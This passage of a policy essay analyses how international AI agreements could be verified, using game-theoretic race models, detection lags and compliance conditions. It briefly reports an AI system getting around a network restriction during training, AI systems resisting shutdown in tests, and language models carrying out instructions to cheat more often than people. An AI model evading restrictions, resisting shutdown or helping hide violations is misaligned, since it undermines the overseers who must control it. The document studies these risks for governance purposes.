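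They also found that firms that had signed such a pledge would rarely want to leave it after learning each other's capabilities. This suggests that rivals should agree on how to share the benefits before they find out who is ahead. The result assumes that a winner can't keep the prize for itself, which is a large assumption for a state that has just become much stronger than everyone else. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, also recommends sharing the prize, in a model where verification slows the development of AGI but makes the last stage of the race less stable.

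### What should the inspector report?

Suppose two states have agreed on complete safety, and Armstrong's payoffs apply with *e* = 1. The leader wins if both comply, so only the laggard can gain by cheating. If the laggard secretly cuts its safety to just below 1 − *Δ*, it wins and gains about 1 − *Δ*, which is 0.9 if it is 0.1 behind but only 0.1 if it is 0.9 behind. If it would lose 0.9 by getting caught, the compliance condition requires a 50% chance of detection when the states are close and 10% when they are far apart.

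Suppose the laggard knows it is behind but thinks both gaps are equally likely. Its best plan is to cut safety to just below 0.9, which wins half the time and gains 0.45 on average. Deterring the laggard takes a 33% chance of detection.

Whether to reveal the capability gap depends on how good the monitoring is. If inspectors catch 40% of violations in time, they deter a laggard that is unsure of the gap, and telling it that the gap is small would lead it to cheat. If they catch only 20%, the unsure laggard cheats, but would stop if it learned it was far behind. An agreement with strong monitoring should therefore keep capabilities out of the inspector's report, while one with weak monitoring might gain from including them.

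Revealing only who is ahead, and not by how much, also has mixed effects. It would reassure a leader that wrongly believed it was behind, as the United States did in 1957. But the other side would learn that it will probably lose if everyone follows the rules.

There is a better case for revealing capabilities before an agreement exists. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that governments exchange the locations of major data centres and updates on their internal AI capabilities. This would help them prepare for verification, and help each side judge whether its rival is close to building something catastrophically dangerous and when both should stop. States can hardly agree on a limit if neither knows what the other can already do. By Emery-Xu's reasoning, such exchanges are also safest early, while a small lead still has little effect on who wins.

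In the models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu and Roussel, each side chooses only once. If rivals can watch each other and respond, as in Fudenberg and Koh's work, each side can also use news of the other's progress to make its own restraint depend on the other's.

Once an agreement is in force, the safer default is to report only whether each side is complying. A sealed AI inspector could in principle do this, within the limits on leakage described earlier. It would avoid revealing that one side's unreleased model had almost caught up with the other's, though both sides could still learn about each other's capabilities by testing released models.

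Deciding what an inspector should report is hardest when it finds a dangerous new capability that breaks no rule. The parties could have it report only that a system on one side has crossed an agreed danger level, without saying whose. But with only two parties, a state that knows its own systems are below the level can infer that its rival's are above it. Learning that the rival is ahead could push that state to race harder. The warning would be less dangerous if it automatically paused the relevant work on both sides, so that neither could respond by cutting safety measures before they had talked.

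The parties also can't solve the problem by having the inspector announce every reassuringly wide lead and otherwise stay quiet. Both sides would soon learn that silence meant the race was close.

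## Does faster detection of a rival's moves help both sides stop?

Two rivals may both want to end a dangerous race, but neither wants to stop while the other carries on. Each therefore needs to find out quickly what the other has done. Better monitoring shortens the detection lag, the time it takes one side to learn of the other's actions. In most models of races that unfold over time, a shorter lag makes restraint easier, but it can make restraint harder when the rivals distrust each other.

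### Two firms that can stop only once

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may end both firms' profits forever. The chance of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard (*λ*), depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. Once both firms have stopped, the hazard disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

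Suppose each firm sees at once when the other stops. Once its rival has stopped, a firm stops too if the hazard is at least as high as the rate at which further progress would raise its own profit. A firm that stops when the two rates are equal therefore knows that its rival will stop immediately, so in every equilibrium both firms have stopped by then. For example, if progress raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.5 and the hazard is 0.1*e*^(0.4*t*), both firms have stopped by about *t* = 4.

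### When the news arrives late

Suppose that news of a stop reaches the other firm at a rate *ω*, so the mean detection lag is 1/*ω*. Until the news arrives, the technology of the firm that stopped stands still while its rival's improves, and the rival's work could still cause a disaster. If the news is slow enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, and racing forever can be an equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Koh work this out for a firm whose own progress raises its profit at rate *α* and whose rival's progress lowers it at rate *β*. The hazard is constant and higher than *α*, so both firms would already prefer to stop together. Let *r* be the rate at which they discount future profits. Per unit of current profit, the possible outcomes are worth:

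- 1/*r* if both stop now;
- 1/(*r* + *λ* − *α* + *β*) if both race forever;
- 1/(*r* + *λ* + *β*) if one stops and the other never finds out.

With *r* = 0.1, *λ* = 1, *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.25, these come to 10, 1.18 and 0.74. Stopping first pays only if news arrives faster than

*rα*/(*λ* − *α* + *β*) = 0.05/0.75 = 1/15.

The firms can therefore tolerate a mean lag of up to 15 units of time, though a race would end in disaster after one unit on average. With a 15-unit lag, the news has a 1 in 16 chance of arriving before the disaster. Such poor monitoring is enough because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for AI. They also violate Fudenberg and Koh's condition that *r* should exceed *α* − *β*, although every payoff in the calculation is still finite.

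With slower news, both firms stopping at once is still an equilibrium, but so is racing forever. With faster news, every equilibrium in this example ends the race, though each firm would still prefer to stop second and earn extra profit during the lag. A firm gains less by holding out when the lag is shorter, so the extra delay shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

Safer AI makes the monitoring requirement stricter. If alignment research cut the hazard from 1 to 0.6, the longest tolerable detection lag would fall from 15 units to 7. Below a hazard of 0.5, even instant detection would not help, because each firm would keep going whatever its rival did.

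### How faster news can hurt

So far each firm has known that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the rival might be a "crazy" type that never stops. This type need not be irrational, since a government that was certain its own AI was safe would also never stop.

Let *p* be the chance that the rival is rational. Trust is then the odds *p*/(1 − *p*). At odds of 0.09, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. Suppose the two have agreed on a date to stop. A firm can keep the agreement, or it can race on until it hears that its rival has stopped. If they have no agreed date, it can stop first and hope that a rational rival follows. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give these values:

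| Mean detection lag | Stop on the agreed date | Race on until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first, with no agreed date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 |

At a lag of 4, a disaster will probably come before confirmation does, so a firm does better to keep the agreement than to wait. At a lag of 1, waiting is safe enough to be the better choice. But both firms reason this way, so neither stops. Stopping first is also worse than racing forever, which is worth 1.18. Stopping first becomes slightly better than racing only when the lag falls to about half a unit.

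Joint stopping fails once the news rate *ω* passes about 0.43, and stopping first becomes viable only when *ω* reaches about 1.79. Between those rates, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than none, though a large one could help.

Trust still matters when detection is instant. If each firm puts the odds that the other is rational rather than crazy at 0.09, Fudenberg and Koh's upper bound on the chance that two rational firms race forever is 30%. At even odds, the bound is about 0.2%. Below odds of about 0.05, both firms race however good the monitoring is.

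The harm comes from being able to wait and see. Rivals could remove that option with a mechanism that halts both sides' chips at the same time, such as the "continue" messages described earlier. Neither side would then have to stop first, at least at the data centres the mechanism controls.

*Racing to Ruin* also assumes that the danger ends when development does. If the systems already built stay dangerous, a firm stops only when

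growth in its own profit from further progress ≤ *λ*′/(*r* + *λ*),

where *λ*′ is the rate at which further progress raises the hazard. Suppose progress raises profit at a rate of 0.4, *λ*′ is 0.2 and *r* is 0.1. With an existing hazard of 0.3, the right side is 0.5 and the firm stops. With an existing hazard of 0.9, it is 0.2 and the firm carries on. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect, since a firm that expects disaster anyway has little future profit to protect. Prompt news of a rival's stop would not change that.

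### When firms can pause and resume

An AI company that pauses a training run can restart it the next day. When stopping is reversible, the latest stopping point no longer limits how far the race can go. The threat to resume can help both sides stop earlier, but it can also sustain a race past that point.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh's September 2026 paper, whose model appeared at the start, firms can change speed whenever they like. They race when the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), pace (advance at the speed *g* of the safety threshold) when it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, and may do either in between. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

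In the middle range, both firms would gain from pacing together, but a firm that slows down alone gets only a short period of safety and loses its lead. Above 1, that short period is valuable enough for a leader to pace for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

In one example from the middle range, a firm with a small lead slows to the safe pace until its rival catches up, then resumes racing. Its payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced throughout. This small loss is enough to stop the firm from slowing down alone.

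Pacing together also requires the leader to give up its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the firm behind races until it has caught up, while the leader eventually waits for it. If safety is too far behind, the leader never waits. A country that valued its lead for military reasons might refuse to give it up even where a profit-seeking firm would agree.

In the middle range, the firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either departs from the agreed pace. The monitor then has to report when someone speeds up, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* it reported when someone stopped.

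### Hidden internal models

Companies often use models internally before releasing them, which gives a cheat time to move ahead. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a new capability stays hidden for a fixed lag *L*, after which the company deploys it and everyone can see it. A firm that secretly races for the whole lag builds up a lead of

*L*(1 − *g*).

If the detection lag is six months and developing safely means moving at half of full speed, a side that cheats gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before its rival can respond. The rival may then race too, but it can't erase that lead.

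With a constant hazard *λ* above the safety threshold, their formula for the value of cheating simplifies to

(1 − *e*^(−*aL*))/*a* + *e*^(−*aL*)/*b*,

where *a* = *r* − *α* + *βg* + *λ* and *b* = *r* − *α* + *β* + *λ*. The value is 1/*b* if detection is immediate and approaches 1/*a* as the lag grows. Pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)). With *r* = 3, *λ* = 0.75 and the other values as before, pacing is worth 0.400. Cheating is worth 0.364 if the rival detects it immediately and 0.444 if it never does. The two sides can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough to keep the value of cheating at or below 0.400.

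| Hazard above the safety threshold | Longest lag that sustains pacing | The same lag as a share of the average time to disaster in a race |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None | – |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 5% |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 55% |
| 1 or more | Any | – |

Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so prompt disclosure makes pacing possible without guaranteeing it.

Alignment research has the same two opposing effects on the tolerable lag. If research lowers the hazard from 0.9 to 0.6 and changes nothing else, the longest tolerable lag falls by about 85%. But if the same research also raises the speed of the safety threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the two sides can sustain pacing at any lag.

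Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through an evaluator like METR working inside the company. The evaluator could report only whether internal work had exceeded the agreed pace, without disclosing capability levels.

The model assumes that an AI system causes no danger and earns nothing until it is deployed. Neither assumption is true of real AI. The OpenAI system that got around a network restriction in September was still in training, and a company can use an unreleased system to speed up its own research. Early danger would make secret racing less attractive, while faster research would make it more attractive. The model also assumes that firms know their rivals are rational, so we can't use it to judge whether distrust would undo the benefit of faster detection.

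### Exposure without a halt

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) replaces the lag with a fixed probability of detection. Developers race over many rounds, and in each one they either follow safety rules or ignore them to move faster. If others find out that a developer is unsafe, it earns nothing in that round. An unsafe developer also risks a setback that would wipe out its gains. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate an equilibrium, and the model tracks which kind of conduct spreads.

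In a short race, exposure makes almost no difference. Suppose the prize is 10,000, the race lasts 100 rounds, and unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast. Against a safe rival, winning adds 150 per round to an unsafe developer's payoff, before accounting for a possible setback, while exposure subtracts only 2.4. Developers would all do better by acting safely if the chance of a setback were above 33%, but safe conduct spreads only above 78%. Between those levels, developers copy one another's unsafe conduct and all end up worse off than if they had all acted safely.

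In the model, a developer that is exposed stays in the race and can still win. The same would be true of a violator if an inspector could prove the violation but couldn't halt the project, no matter how quickly the inspector reported it.

In a race of a million rounds, the prize adds almost nothing to each round's earnings, so the chance of exposure decides whether safe conduct has the advantage. If the chance of a setback is 10%, safe conduct has the advantage under Han and colleagues' payoffs once the chance of exposure in each round is above about 44%. If an exposed developer also lost its earnings in every later round, the result would be the same as if every violation were exposed. A lasting penalty can therefore make up for infrequent detection in a long race, but not in a short one.

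Han and colleagues argue that some long races have too much monitoring. With a 50% chance that unsafe development is exposed, developers in an all-safe population each earn 1 per round, while those in an all-unsafe population would each earn 1.35. Han and colleagues also tested setbacks that harm every developer in the race, but their calculation leaves out effects on everyone else, so it is a poor guide to technology that could cause a public catastrophe.

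These evolutionary models predict how common a type of conduct becomes in a population, which may differ from what any one decision-maker does. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compared an evolutionary model's predictions with the choices of a language model from the Qwen family. The evolutionary model predicted unsafe choices 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9% of the time at low, medium and high risk. Qwen never chose the unsafe option at any risk level when the game was about technology, but did so up to about a third of the time under other stories with identical rules. A similar evolutionary model did better with people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. It reproduced the drop in unsafe choices at the highest risk level, but only after the researchers had fitted it to their data.

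### More players and unequal players

In *Racing to Ruin*, adding firms does not change the latest stopping point if firms can observe each other instantly and reliably. Each firm that stops knows that the others will see it stop, and the last firm left prefers to stop too. Fudenberg and Koh do not extend their results on delayed news and distrust to larger groups.

Han and colleagues find that safe conduct is harder to sustain when there are more developers, because a single unsafe developer can win the race. If each developer independently had a 10% chance of acting unsafely, the chance that at least one did so would be 19% with two developers and 65% with ten. An agreement between the United States and China could fail if a third country or a company outside the agreement kept racing.

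Inequality between developers can make a race safer, though. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) put the same game on networks in which a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe conduct became much less common in short races where safety was better for everyone. When the best-connected developers were made to follow the rules, many others copied them. The benefit largely disappeared when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of connections, so it depends on well-connected developers also earning more. It also has little bearing on a contest between two states, because there is no large group to copy the leader.

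In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, one firm can get ahead of the other, but the firms have the same profits, patience and top speed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) instead gives a leading and a following country different rates of progress. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If only the leader pauses, the supply of these ideas runs out as the gap closes, so the follower takes 12 months to catch up. Under an agreement, if the follower secretly resumes work, the leader has those 12 months, less any delay in acting, to respond.

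A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Closely matched rivals may therefore need much faster detection, even if neither is more inclined to cheat.

### False signals

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that news of a stop is always true. In practice, a state could leave its declared chips idle and move the work elsewhere. A rival that believed the signal would stop, and in that model it could never restart. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the corresponding danger is a false report of cheating, because pacing depends on the threat to respond to cheating by racing forever. With a 1% chance of a false report each month, a five-year agreement would end early about 45% of the time. A monitor that was faster because it checked less carefully could easily raise the chance of a false report.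 Temporary penalties would limit the damage, but they would also deter cheating less.

Models of the press as a watchdog address this problem more directly. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), reporting on developers' misconduct can lead them to behave safely, but not if the reports are too unreliable or cost too much to obtain. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) gives reporters interests of their own. Under some incentives, factual reporting collapses and unsafe development rises. When reporters investigate developers well, regulators stop investing properly in their own checks. Governments that relied on a good AI monitor might similarly neglect the human intelligence work they would need if somebody corrupted the monitor.

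### When AI changes the speed of detection

In most of these models, the quality of monitoring stays fixed while the technology advances. But AI could help both inspectors and cheaters, so the detection lag could shrink or grow during an agreement.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models the contest between hiding and detecting nuclear weapons programmes. In the model, AI makes covert programmes easier, while detection improves separately through occasional upgrades comparable to environmental sampling or routine high-resolution satellite imagery. Risk climbs steeply if major upgrades arrive later than about the third year. The study explores scenarios rather than making a forecast, but it illustrates how AI agreements could also be hard to verify, because a cheat's tools may improve continuously while inspectors have to wait for the next large advance.

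Gan shows that the time to respond can shrink even if AI capabilities stand still. In his example, both countries pause, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the follower broke the agreement at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After two years, its extra computing power would cut that to 5.74 months.

Shorter response times require more monitoring, and each country will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, the monitoring required equals the most the countries will pay for 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower needs 6.89 months to catch up. By comparison, the pause in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan lasts five years.

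| Change to the example | How long the two countries can sustain the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both carry out matching, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

Gan chose many of the inputs for illustration and took others from the AI Futures Project's scenario, so the dates are not predictions. He counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets it might reveal. In his model, the agreement would last longer if AI inspection used fewer resources, but halving those resources adds only about 13 months. Halting the growth of computing power, as Forethought suggests, would address the cause directly.

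## Do the gains outweigh the stronger temptation to cheat?

Controllable AI makes a secret project more tempting by making it safer for the state that runs it, but it also gives rivals better ways to find the project. The compliance condition accounts for both effects. Under it, cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection in time is at least *G*/(*G* + *L*). Whether the gains outweigh the stronger temptation depends mostly on how much a state could gain by cheating and whether anyone could still punish it after it succeeded.

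### Adding the risk of an accident

The basic condition left out the danger that a secret project poses to its owner. Suppose the project has a chance *q* of a loss of control that would cost the violator *H*. If nobody catches it, its expected gain is no longer *G* but

(1 − *q*)*G* − *qH*.

With *G* = 10, *H* = 30 and *q* = 20%, the expected gain from cheating is 8 − 6 = 2. If the penalty *L* is 30, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating is 2/32, or about 6%. If alignment research cuts *q* to zero, the expected gain rises to 10 and the required chance of detection quadruples to 25%. If *q* were above 25%, cheating would lose on average even without monitoring.

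These numbers are illustrative. They also assume that a rival that catches the project halts it before any accident happens.

Deterrence depends on the violator's own estimate of *q*. A government that wrongly thinks its AI is safe will behave as if *q* were zero. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that apparent success with alignment could make governments and companies complacent. They compare this to nuclear deterrence, which states treat as if it will never fail because it hasn't failed yet. The temptation to cheat could therefore grow before anyone has solved the control problem.

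The table shows how the requirements change as the stakes rise. The last two columns express each requirement as a monthly chance of discovery, for violations that take ten months or two months to benefit the violator.

| Case | Expected gain | Penalty | Required chance of detection | Per month over 10 months | Per month over 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky AI (*q* = 20%) | 2 | 30 | 6% | 0.6% | 3% |
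| Controllable AI | 10 | 30 | 25% | 3% | 13% |
| Controllable AI, larger prize | 100 | 30 | 77% | 14% | 52% |
| The same, but the winner can shrug off penalties | 100 | 5 | 95% | 26% | 78% |

A state might need little more than satellite images and the occasional defector to reach 6%. Reaching 25% is harder, because a cheat will choose the least protected route. In the earlier example, searches found only 20% of hidden sites. AI analysis would only have to raise this to 25%, a modest improvement. Baker and colleagues add that a cheat could spread small violations over several routes, which might make detection more or less likely depending on how the checks overlap.

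At 77%, monitors would have to find more than three in four hidden projects before the gains outweighed the stronger temptation to cheat. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) gives an idea of how far away that is. If owners don't try to hide their data centres, outsiders can mostly detect sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip). If owners do try, nobody can rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000. The paper predicts that searching for unknown chips will become intractable sooner than monitoring known ones. It doesn't conclude that research should focus on the search, because progress there may be harder.

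No combination of existing methods comes close to a reliable 95% chance of detection. Raising the penalty would help more than improving the monitor. With a prize of 100, raising the penalty from 5 to 30 lowers the required chance from 95% to 77%, and raising it to 300 lowers it to 25%. But penalties that large are possible only while the violator is still weak enough to suffer from them, which is another reason to pause suspect work early.

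### What obedient AI gives a cheat

A government that breaks a treaty usually needs people to do the work, and some of them may refuse or talk. *Treaty-Following AI* gives five reasons why AI agents that obey their government and ignore the law would make violations more likely:

- they lack the moral objections that many officials would have;
- they are less likely to leak, and can share information freely because they needn't fear leaks by other agents;
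- foreign sanctions, travel bans and international prosecution don't threaten them personally;
- they have no career or legal position to lose if a later government disapproves;
- they may be better than people at hiding what they did and for whom.

Only the last of these requires unusual skill. An AI agent no more capable than the officials it replaced would still remove most of the human obstacles to cheating.

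Replacing staff with AI could make leaks much less likely. In the earlier example, there was a 64% chance that at least one of the 50 people who knew of a secret project would report it. If technical monitoring separately had a 20% chance of finding the project, the combined chance of detection would be 71%. With only 10 staff, the combined chance would fall to 35%. To restore it to 71%, technical monitoring would have to find 64% of such projects instead of 20%. Much of AI's improvement to monitoring could therefore go toward making up for the human informants it replaced.

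The best experimental evidence on refusal comes from the 13 experiments in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025). In the first two main studies, with 597 and 801 people, participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When a machine reported for them, about 75% asked for honesty if they gave it exact rules, about 50% if they chose examples to train it on, and only about 15% if they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

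People cheated most when they could get a dishonest result without saying how to get it. An official who tells an AI agent to make a laboratory "as competitive as possible" is in a similar position to someone turning that dial. The official can later deny having ordered a violation, and may even believe the denial.

Köbis and colleagues then had people write instructions in ordinary language. In the die-roll task, the writers did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked other people. But language models obeyed more often than people did, both in that task and in one where participants could underreport income to avoid a tax that went to the Red Cross. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully across the two tasks, although refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task.

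Refusals make a project harder to keep secret as well as harder to staff. If 40% of the people a government approached agreed to help, it would have to approach 50 to recruit 20, and the 30 who refused would know something about the project. This is only an illustration, because a government can select loyal staff, while these participants were anonymous Americans playing for small sums. The models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are also old now.

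Warnings against dishonesty made the models less likely to comply with requests to cheat, but general reminders had little effect on three of the four models in the die-roll task. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on the particular form of cheating, added to the end of the user's instructions. A treaty could not rely on such a warning, because a government that wants to cheat writes those instructions and will leave the ban out.

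Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may help an inspector by leaving more evidence than delegating to people. An official can give a person a spoken order, whereas an AI agent's instructions usually exist as text. If an agreement requires hashed records of agents' work, violations at declared sites could become riskier than they were with human staff, although the government can turn the records off at a hidden site.

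AI can also speed up the project itself, so deterrence requires a higher chance of discovery each month, as the last two columns of the table show.

### Where the main positions differ

*Treaty-Following AI* makes the most optimistic case. It argues that bound agents would make a state's promises last. It also suggests that countries outside the race could open their markets only to AI agents that meet agreed standards, which would give companies a commercial reason to build such agents. Rendall and colleagues similarly think that highly capable AI could help monitor arms control and make commitments binding, but they add that binding commitments would also create new opportunities for coercion.

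These arguments are about what AI could do for rivals that had already solved the problems of backdoors, hidden copies and unreliable agents. They are a good reason to work on those problems, but not yet a good reason for a state to rely on the solutions.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) take the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, an analysis for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation. They argue that China wants arms control because it intends to cheat and because it is behind, so slowing everyone else would help it. They say American courts and institutions would make the United States comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own laboratories didn't have to. They also consider meaningful verification almost impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing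 campaign with no change that an inspector could see.

Their history is more persuasive on punishment than on detection. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles between the wars, but lacked the will to enforce it. That makes *L* zero in the compliance condition, so a cheat loses nothing even if detection is certain, and an AI inspector can't change that.

Dodge and Hochberg would instead deny China chips, chip-making tools, cloud access and expertise, while the United States moves as fast as it can. But their own examples show that such controls leak badly. Singapore charged three men with misrepresenting the destination of servers, and a Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Denial and verification both depend on knowing where the chips are and who is using them, so better tracking would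 help with either policy. Moving as fast as possible also does nothing to prevent accidents. Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that AI systems have resisted shutdown in tests, but treat this as a reason to control who has the technology.

They infer China's intentions largely from its record on trade agreements and from the conduct of other authoritarian states. Rendall and colleagues, by contrast, say that China isn't obviously racing towards superintelligence, at least in public. They cite research that traces the story of such a race almost entirely to people associated with the United States, and add that China might start to race if it came to believe that story. Neither account can show what China would do once a treaty gave it something to gain by cheating.

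A third position is that rivals need little trust if both fear the same accident. In the winner-take-all race described earlier, Roussel and colleagues find that evenly matched states would pause without any trust once the harm from a catastrophe is about nine times the value of a safe win. If the loser kept 30% of the prize, about six times would be enough. They argue that concern about AI is rising, citing a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, public opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several governments founded in 2023 and 2024.

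Policy has not moved steadily in that direction. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, as Dodge and Hochberg recall. Alarm among researchers and voters is also weak evidence of how much a government would give up to avoid the risk.

Intent alignment poses a deeper problem for the shared-risk argument because it reduces the risk that states share. Suppose alignment research cut the chance of catastrophe in Roussel's model from 15% to 5%, while racing still gave the same speed advantage. With the other assumptions unchanged, a catastrophe would have to be about 32 times as bad as a safe win is good before each state would pause without trusting the other. Even if each expected the other to pause, it would have to be 6.8 times as bad, up from 1.6 at the 15% risk. Shared fear can support an agreement while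 states are unsure they can control AI, but the agreement needs other support by the time they can.

### Will verification be ready in time?

Most of the tools for cheating will arrive without special effort, because companies already want agents that need few staff, do research quickly and follow orders. Sealed inspection rooms, trusted sensors and treaty-following agents have far fewer customers, so governments would have to pay for much of their development.

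In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) describe a similar gap across the whole economy. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time and experience. They warn that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence when both systems have the same blind spots. Their model doesn't concern treaties, and counting chips takes less expert judgement than many of the tasks they discuss, so the warning applies mainly to inspectors that have to judge research plans and code.

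Delay could make cheating harder to deter if the prize keeps growing. Suppose *G* starts at 10 and doubles every year, while *L* stays at 30. The required chance of detection rises from 25% now to 40% after one year, 73% after three and 91% after five. Harack and colleagues estimated that checking rules on data-centre computation would take five years of serious effort. By then, tools designed to meet a 25% requirement would be far too weak. If an early, limited agreement slowed the prize's growth to one doubling every two years, the requirement after five years would be 65%, which is still demanding but leaves more room for imperfect tools.

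*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* explores what happens if more states try to build a bomb once detection falls behind. In its most extreme AI scenario, this opportunism more than triples the ten-year chance of undetected proliferation, to 76%. A crash programme to improve detection would reduce that to about 59%. In a milder scenario, the same kind of programme cuts the chance from about 30% to 12%. The figures depend on invented scenarios, but they suggest that investing in detection achieves more before AI has made concealment much easier.

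Governments could also start testing equipment before they agree on what to limit. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted. He thinks AI would need much shorter cycles of testing and revision. Even then, better monitoring may not be enough, because states may share less data if they fear what a rival's AI could infer from it. Political opponents can then use the remaining uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks.

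### Which agreements could work first?

The most promising agreements, such as one on incident reporting, give a cheat little to gain and do little harm if they fail. A government that hides an accident may avoid embarrassment, but it seldom gains a decisive lead. If hiding an accident is worth 1 and losing the other side's warnings is a loss of 3, deterrence requires a 25% chance of detection. A gain of 10 and a penalty of 30 would require the same chance, but a failure would then harm the honest side much more. The communication channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could develop to include incident reporting.

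Daley proposes a somewhat stronger bargain, in which both sides declare large training runs in advance but remain free to carry them out. He thinks this "reciprocal warning" is plausible if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly and both would prefer openness to an emergency effort to catch up. A leader that expected its advantage to be decisive would refuse. The monitoring also has to work during training, since a warning is too late once a model has been trained and copied.

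Joint safety research may be even easier, and Rendall and colleagues think it could succeed where other initiatives fail. Whichever side builds superintelligence first, the other benefits if the builder knows how to control it. The research would be worth doing to prevent accidents, even though it would lower *q* and any limits on AI development would therefore need better monitoring.

The balance varies more for limits on how AI is used. A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches is almost impossible to verify from outside, and Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating such decisions. But a state that fears a mistaken launch has its own reason to keep the promise. A ban on AI cyberattacks is less promising because attacks can be valuable, hard to trace and possible with few chips. Use limits could therefore come early where a state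 would gain little by breaking them, but much later for activities that depend on secrecy.

Agreements to pace AI development would probably follow. Because both sides keep advancing, a side that cheats gains only the difference between its secret speed and the permitted speed. If early detection keeps that difference small, the 25% example is a reasonable guide, and chip registers, re-running and AI-assisted searches might together meet that figure. They would not be enough if a few months' lead were worth 100.

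A full halt is easier to monitor in one respect, because any large training run would be a violation whatever its purpose. In most other respects it is the hardest agreement to keep. A secret project gains ground on a rival that has stopped, and the halt has to cover research that leaves few physical traces. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking such limits, aimed at covert projects, high-risk organisations, the use of declared chips and the wider spread of the technology. It ranks them by informally judged costs and benefits, not by tested detection rates.

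The length of a halt matters too. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.61 during the first year of the halt. A nine-month limit on detecting and answering a violation would therefore be short enough at first but too long by the end of the year. But the leader is exposed only until it responds or the halt ends. In a one-year halt, a follower that began cheating after four months would have only eight months left, too few to draw level even if nobody noticed. If the two sides renewed the halt for a second year, a follower that cheated from the first day of that year could draw level with more than three months left. The second halt would need much faster detection than the first, so the monitoring would have to improve before the renewal.
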